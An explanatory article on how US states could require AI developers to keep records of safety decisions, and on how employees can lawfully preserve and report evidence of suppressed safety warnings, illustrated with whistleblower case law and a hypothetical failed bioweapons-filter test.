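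Nuclear plants in the United States must keep records of work that affects safety. The record of an inspection or test must state who carried it out, what the result was, whether it was acceptable and what the plant did about any deficiency. An operator may make some changes to its plant without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's prior approval, but it must record why approval was not needed and keep records of changes to the facility until its license ends. Similar rules for the AI developer would preserve a record of the 14 failures and the reason someone considered them acceptable, though not necessarily the engineer's objection.

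The audit rule seems the best model for AI, because it captures dissent without requiring a company to archive everything. A team can still fail to record a disagreement or decide that it was not significant. Regulators reduce this risk by inspecting audit firms and reading their files. No American state has given an official the job of reading an AI developer's internal safety assessments.

### Objections to requiring more

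People may write a required document mainly to protect the company. They may become more guarded, as the Fed's members did after 1993, and a developer's lawyers could fill a release record with reassuring phrases. This risk is greatest when a law requires only summaries and conclusions, because raw test results and objections in the objector's own words are harder to gloss over. But even a bland record commits the company to one account of what happened, which a witness can later contradict.

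Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If three people each spent ten hours recording a release decision, and a developer made 12 such decisions a year, the total would be 360 hours, or about a fifth of one employee's working year. An audit would cost much more, and so would complying with slightly different rules in every state. The states have partly addressed these differences. California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved one. Illinois allows a federal substitute for its act more generally, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

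Developers have a better argument about trade secrets. A full record of a safety decision might describe an unreleased model or a way around its filter, which a competitor or criminal could use. This is a good reason to restrict who reads the record, and all three states allow redactions for it, but it's a much weaker reason not to keep the record at all. The company can store the record in a restricted archive and have the auditor read it on the premises, as Illinois permits.

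### Proposals for a log of safety decisions

None of the three state laws requires a log of safety decisions. New York's original bill came closest, but the revision history it would have required covered changes to the safety protocol rather than the decisions a company made under it. The state could still go further without a new statute, because the final RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information about what a company did after an incident. It isn't clear that this power extends to making developers keep internal records.

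A developer could also bind itself through its framework, since all three states can penalize a large developer for breaking its own. If the company in the example had promised in its framework to record every written objection to a release and keep it for five years after withdrawing the model, omitting the engineer's message would have been a violation. But the risk of a penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out. A developer could also remove a promise it regretted, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

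A short amendment would avoid relying on the company's goodwill. Legislators could require developers to keep the full assessment behind each published summary, along with any written objection to the release, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. They could also add failure to keep these records to the list of violations. The rule would have to cover objections made in chat and make the manager who receives one responsible for saving it. Otherwise, the engineer's message would still survive only if she copied it into the official file before the server deleted it.

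## Can employees lawfully preserve the evidence themselves?

If an employee tries to save a safety warning that she thinks is about to disappear, her legal risk depends mostly on what she saves and where she keeps it. Describing the warning in an email on the company's own system is rarely a legal problem, but taking company files home can get her fired and has occasionally led to criminal charges. Laws vary by state and country, and contracts differ too, so this is general information, not legal advice.

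### Raising the concern in writing

The safest step is to repeat the concern inside the company, somewhere messages are kept longer than chats, such as email, an issue tracker or a comment on the draft risk assessment. The employee can say what she saw, what she thinks should happen and why, and ask her manager for a written reply. A reply would show what he knew and how he justified the decision. If he doesn't answer, her message is still a record that she told him.

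She can also quote the chat message in her email before the server deletes it, unless company policy forbids this. Turning on chat history might not save earlier messages.

Companies eventually delete email too, and an employee usually loses access to it on the day she is dismissed. Her own dated notes can replace part of that record. A useful note records who said what, when and where, as close to word for word as possible, and separates what she saw from what she suspects. If she keeps it outside the company's systems, it should leave out trade secrets such as model designs, test prompts and unpublished results. Even a note without trade secrets may breach a broadly worded confidentiality agreement, so it is worth asking a lawyer first. Secretly recording a call is much riskier, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

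### How courts use notes

In US federal courts, an employee usually can't use her notes as proof of what happened, because the hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court. But she can use them to refresh her memory before or while testifying, though the other side may then get to read them. If she no longer remembers enough to testify fully, the judge may let her lawyer read a note aloud, provided she made it while the events were fresh in her memory and it accurately reflects what she knew. If the company accuses her of inventing her story after it fired her, a note written months before the firing can help rebut that.

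An employee can testify in court about a manager's chat message that the company's server erased. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude what a manager wrote about his job when the employee offers it as evidence against the company. Another rule normally requires the original to prove what a document said, but it allows other evidence if the original is gone, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith.

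A note from the same day may also help her show, under Rule 37(e), that losing the message harmed her case, because the note gives the judge some idea of what the message contained.

The original message would still be much better evidence, because it would show the exact words, the sender, the time and the surrounding messages. If she has only a note, the company can argue that she misunderstood a joke or left out the next sentence. It can also question the date, since anyone can backdate a private file. Emailing the note to her lawyer the same day makes it harder to allege backdating.

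### Listing documents and sending a preservation demand

An employee can list where documents are instead of copying them. An entry might give a file's name, folder, owner and date, or the number of a test run. In a later lawsuit or investigation, her lawyer or a regulator can ask for that particular file, and the company will find it harder to deny that it exists. File names can reveal secrets too, so the list should be no more detailed than necessary.

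Her lawyer can also send the company a preservation demand, a letter that identifies the records to keep and asks the company to suspend automatic deletion. The letter makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not foresee a lawsuit. But she needs a plausible legal claim. She may have one if her bosses punished her for reporting a danger, but probably not if she merely disagrees with a release decision.

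A court can sometimes order preservation before anyone sues. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court explained that a future plaintiff in that state can ask for such an order if there is a real risk of losing evidence and something beyond her control prevents her from suing immediately. California has a similar procedure, but people may not use it just to find out whether they have a claim. A letter or court order will probably arrive too late to save a message that lasts 24 hours, but it can save the emails, test logs and later messages that show what the message was about.

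### What happens when employees take documents

Taking documents gives an employee the best evidence but also carries the most legal risk. The leading cases involve workplace discrimination, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat a safety researcher.

Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, joined a lawsuit accusing her employer of paying women less than men. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might be "even remotely helpful." She had none about pay, but she believed her supervisor was retaliating against her for joining the lawsuit, so she sent the lawyers emails about her performance and files on customers' claims. The claim files did not prove retaliation, but they reminded her of incidents she saw as retaliation. Her employer fired her for disclosing confidential information.

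In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Niswander. The court said she could have written notes about the incidents instead of handing over customers' private information. It added that its analysis would have differed if the documents had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, did better. She believed the company had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. According to the opinion in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), she copied more than 1,800 pages from files she could open as part of her job, some containing colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries, and gave them to her lawyers. After she sued, she also copied the man's performance review, which said he needed to improve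 in several areas. Her lawyers surprised him with it when they questioned him under oath, and the company fired her.

The trial judge told the jury that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully fire her for taking the review, but not because her lawyers had used it in her case. The jury found for her, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld that distinction five to two. The court reinstated a judgment of $10,649,117, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma*. That sum covered both the firing and the lost promotion.

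*Niswander* listed six factors for courts to weigh, and *Quinlan* expanded them to seven. The table combines the main ones.

| Question for the court | Better for the employee | Worse for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| How did she get the document? | She came across it in her normal work | She searched for it outside her duties |
| Who received it? | Only her lawyer | People with no right to see it |
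| What does it contain? | Direct evidence for her claim | Trade secrets, legal advice or other people's private data |
| Did company policy forbid what she did? | There was no clear rule | She broke a clear rule |
| Why did she copy it? | The company would probably have discarded it | She thought it might be useful someday |
| Could she have preserved the evidence lawfully? | No | Notes or a request through the court would have been enough |

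Under *Quinlan*, courts also consider whether using the document unduly disrupted the company's business, and how a ruling either way would affect the purpose of the discrimination law and the balance between employers' and employees' rights.

Automatic deletion could help the employee here. According to Proskauer (2010), under *Quinlan* it counts in her favor if the company would probably have destroyed the document in the ordinary course of business. A chat that is deleted after 24 hours fits that description. If she took a screenshot of one message her manager had sent her and showed it only to her lawyer, she would have a good answer to most of the questions in the table. But if she could have quoted the same message in a company email, her answer to the last question would count against her.

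The judges in *Niswander* disagreed about how much that last question should matter. Judge McKeague thought an employee may not break company policy to preserve evidence if she can preserve it another way. Judge Gilman, who wrote the main opinion, thought breaking the policy might still be reasonable, for example when an employee who believes she is suffering discrimination takes documents to a lawyer for advice.

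Two other rulings described in *Niswander* show that how an employee finds a document can matter a lot. In 1996, the appeals court that covers California ruled against a man who had searched his supervisor's desk at night, copied papers from a file marked "personal/sensitive" and shown them to a colleague. In 1998, another appeals court revived the case of a manager who had found documents on a computer his employer had issued to him, given them to his lawyer and refused to return them.

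Lawyers for both employees and employers see problems with this law. The Whistleblowers Blog argues that companies use confidentiality rules to stop staff from proving illegal conduct. Proskauer complains that *Quinlan* lets employees who have hired a lawyer search confidential files freely, because disciplining them afterward becomes "extraordinarily risky."

An AI developer has a particularly good reason to stop staff from removing files, because a sensitive test report is easier to steal from a home laptop than from the company's systems. The company also may not be able to tell whether someone downloading documents is preserving evidence or preparing to join a competitor. It can fairly forbid downloading for either purpose, but its position is much stronger if staff can report concerns through a channel that keeps a lasting record.

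Employees can also face lawsuits and prosecution. The law firm Seyfarth lists possible claims against someone who takes documents, including breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and computer fraud, but advises companies to first consider what claims the employee might have against them. Ivonne Saavedra, a school board clerk in New Jersey, allegedly took 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals, while pursuing a discrimination case. After her lawyer gave copies to the board during discovery, the board reported her, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. The state's supreme court refused to dismiss the charges and said *Quinlan* did not protect employees from prosecution, though she could argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to the records.

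### Who California protects, and for telling whom

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a salesperson who overhears that a test failed probably would not. Contractors would not qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted.

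The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a danger need not involve breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 closes that gap only for catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

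The California Legislature also limited who may receive the information. The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Employees the act doesn't cover can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to government agencies and to people within the company who can deal with it.

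A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That burden could matter in a case like the one Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. A dated email about her safety concerns could show that she raised them before the company acted, though those concerns might fall outside SB 53.

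Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its response. The company must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a warning, but the act doesn't require companies to keep the reports for any set period. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the employee must show that the company punished her for the report, and the company may say it never knew she had made it.

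SB 53 protects disclosing information but does not specify whether an employee may copy documents to support a disclosure. A California court might therefore have to weigh many of the questions considered in *Niswander* and *Quinlan*.

### Trade secrets, investors and European law

Under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an employee isn't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. She may also include the trade secret in a sealed court filing. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to files. It also doesn't expressly block a claim that she broke her contract.

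Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a report to the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule could help a researcher whose employer told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, but not one whose employer had been honest with investors about a dangerous model.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in some respects. From August 2, 2026, it covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can protect contractors as well as employees. People who report under the directive are generally not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Companies with at least 50 workers normally need an internal reporting channel and must keep a record of each report. The risk that someone will destroy evidence can help justify going public without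 first reporting to an authority. But each country applies the directive through its own laws, and a researcher employed in California may not be able to use those laws to challenge her dismissal there.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people than SB 53 does. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

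In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is not yet clear what form the Democrats' work on AI will take.

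Another bill could weaken the existing protection. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on the package, says that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It isn't clear whether that includes the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, which are in the state's Labor Code.

### The employee's own duty to preserve

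An employee who expects to sue her employer has the same duty to preserve evidence as the company. She should turn off the timers on any Signal chats about the dispute and keep her notes, drafts and old phone, including anything that makes her look bad. If she later realizes a note was wrong, she should add a dated correction and leave the original unchanged. A judge who finds that she deleted messages to keep them from the company could dismiss her case. She might also lose the right to describe a deleted message in her own words.

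Someone who has already taken company files may breach her contract if she keeps them, or destroy evidence if she deletes them. She should stop using or sharing them and ask a lawyer to arrange their return in a way that preserves a copy.

### Where AI staff can get advice

An employment lawyer who has handled whistleblower cases is the best person to ask before taking any of the riskier steps. Several nonprofits can help people find a lawyer or think through a concern. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project give whistleblowers legal help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative created a service called Third Opinion so that AI staff could ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Psst.org has offered tech workers an encrypted "digital safe" to leave information in.

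Before sharing any details, an employee should find out whether she is talking to a lawyer who can advise her in confidence. Federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers and officials, so sending company secrets to a nonprofit's technical adviser could be a breach even if the adviser never repeats them. She should also make contact from her own device and account, because her employer may be able to search the ones it provides.

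### A failed test and a 24-hour chat

Suppose a researcher in California tests models for a large AI developer. On Thursday, February 25, 2027, the filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons fails a test. The following Monday, her manager writes in a chat, "We're leaving Thursday's filter test out of the release report." The server will delete the message 24 hours later.

At 3:20 p.m. on Monday, she emails her manager and copies in the head of risk assessment. She quotes his message and writes, "The filter failed that test, and I think the report should say so. Who decided to leave it out, and why?" She doesn't copy in a company lawyer, because that could give the company an excuse to withhold the email later. That evening, she writes a short note at home recording the date of the test, the time of the chat and her objection, but no test prompts or results.

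On Tuesday, the manager replies that the test used an old version of the filter. If that is true, leaving the test out may be reasonable, and the email will help the company show that it acted in good faith. The employee checks the test log, which she is allowed to open, and finds that the test used the final version. She emails him to say so and notes where the log is stored.

The company publishes the report on March 15 without the test. She may now have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke SB 53's rule against misleading statements. The next day, she calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, describes what happened and says where to find the log. She doesn't send the log, because the attorney general can demand it from the company. When her manager fires her in April, her lawyer sends a preservation demand.

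| Her step | What it helps prove later | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Email quoting the chat, March 1 | Her manager knew of the objection two weeks before publication | That she quoted him exactly, though his reply may confirm it |
| Private note, March 1 | Her account has not changed since that day | That she was right about the test |
| Email about the log, March 2 | She told him that his explanation was wrong | Who made the final decision |
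| Report to the attorney general, March 16 | She reported the omission before the company fired her | That the company knew she had reported it, or that the omission was illegal |
| Lawyer's letter, April | The company knew it had to preserve the records | What the company had already deleted |

A screenshot of the chat on her own phone would have proved the manager's exact words. But it could have given the company a separate reason to fire her, and his reply to her email already largely confirms what he wrote.

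If she had stopped after the first exchange of emails and stayed in her job, the emails might not have lasted. Under an 18-month schedule like Google's, the company would delete both sides in late summer 2028. An investigator arriving later might find only her private note, which records her objection to leaving out a test but not how badly the filter had failed.
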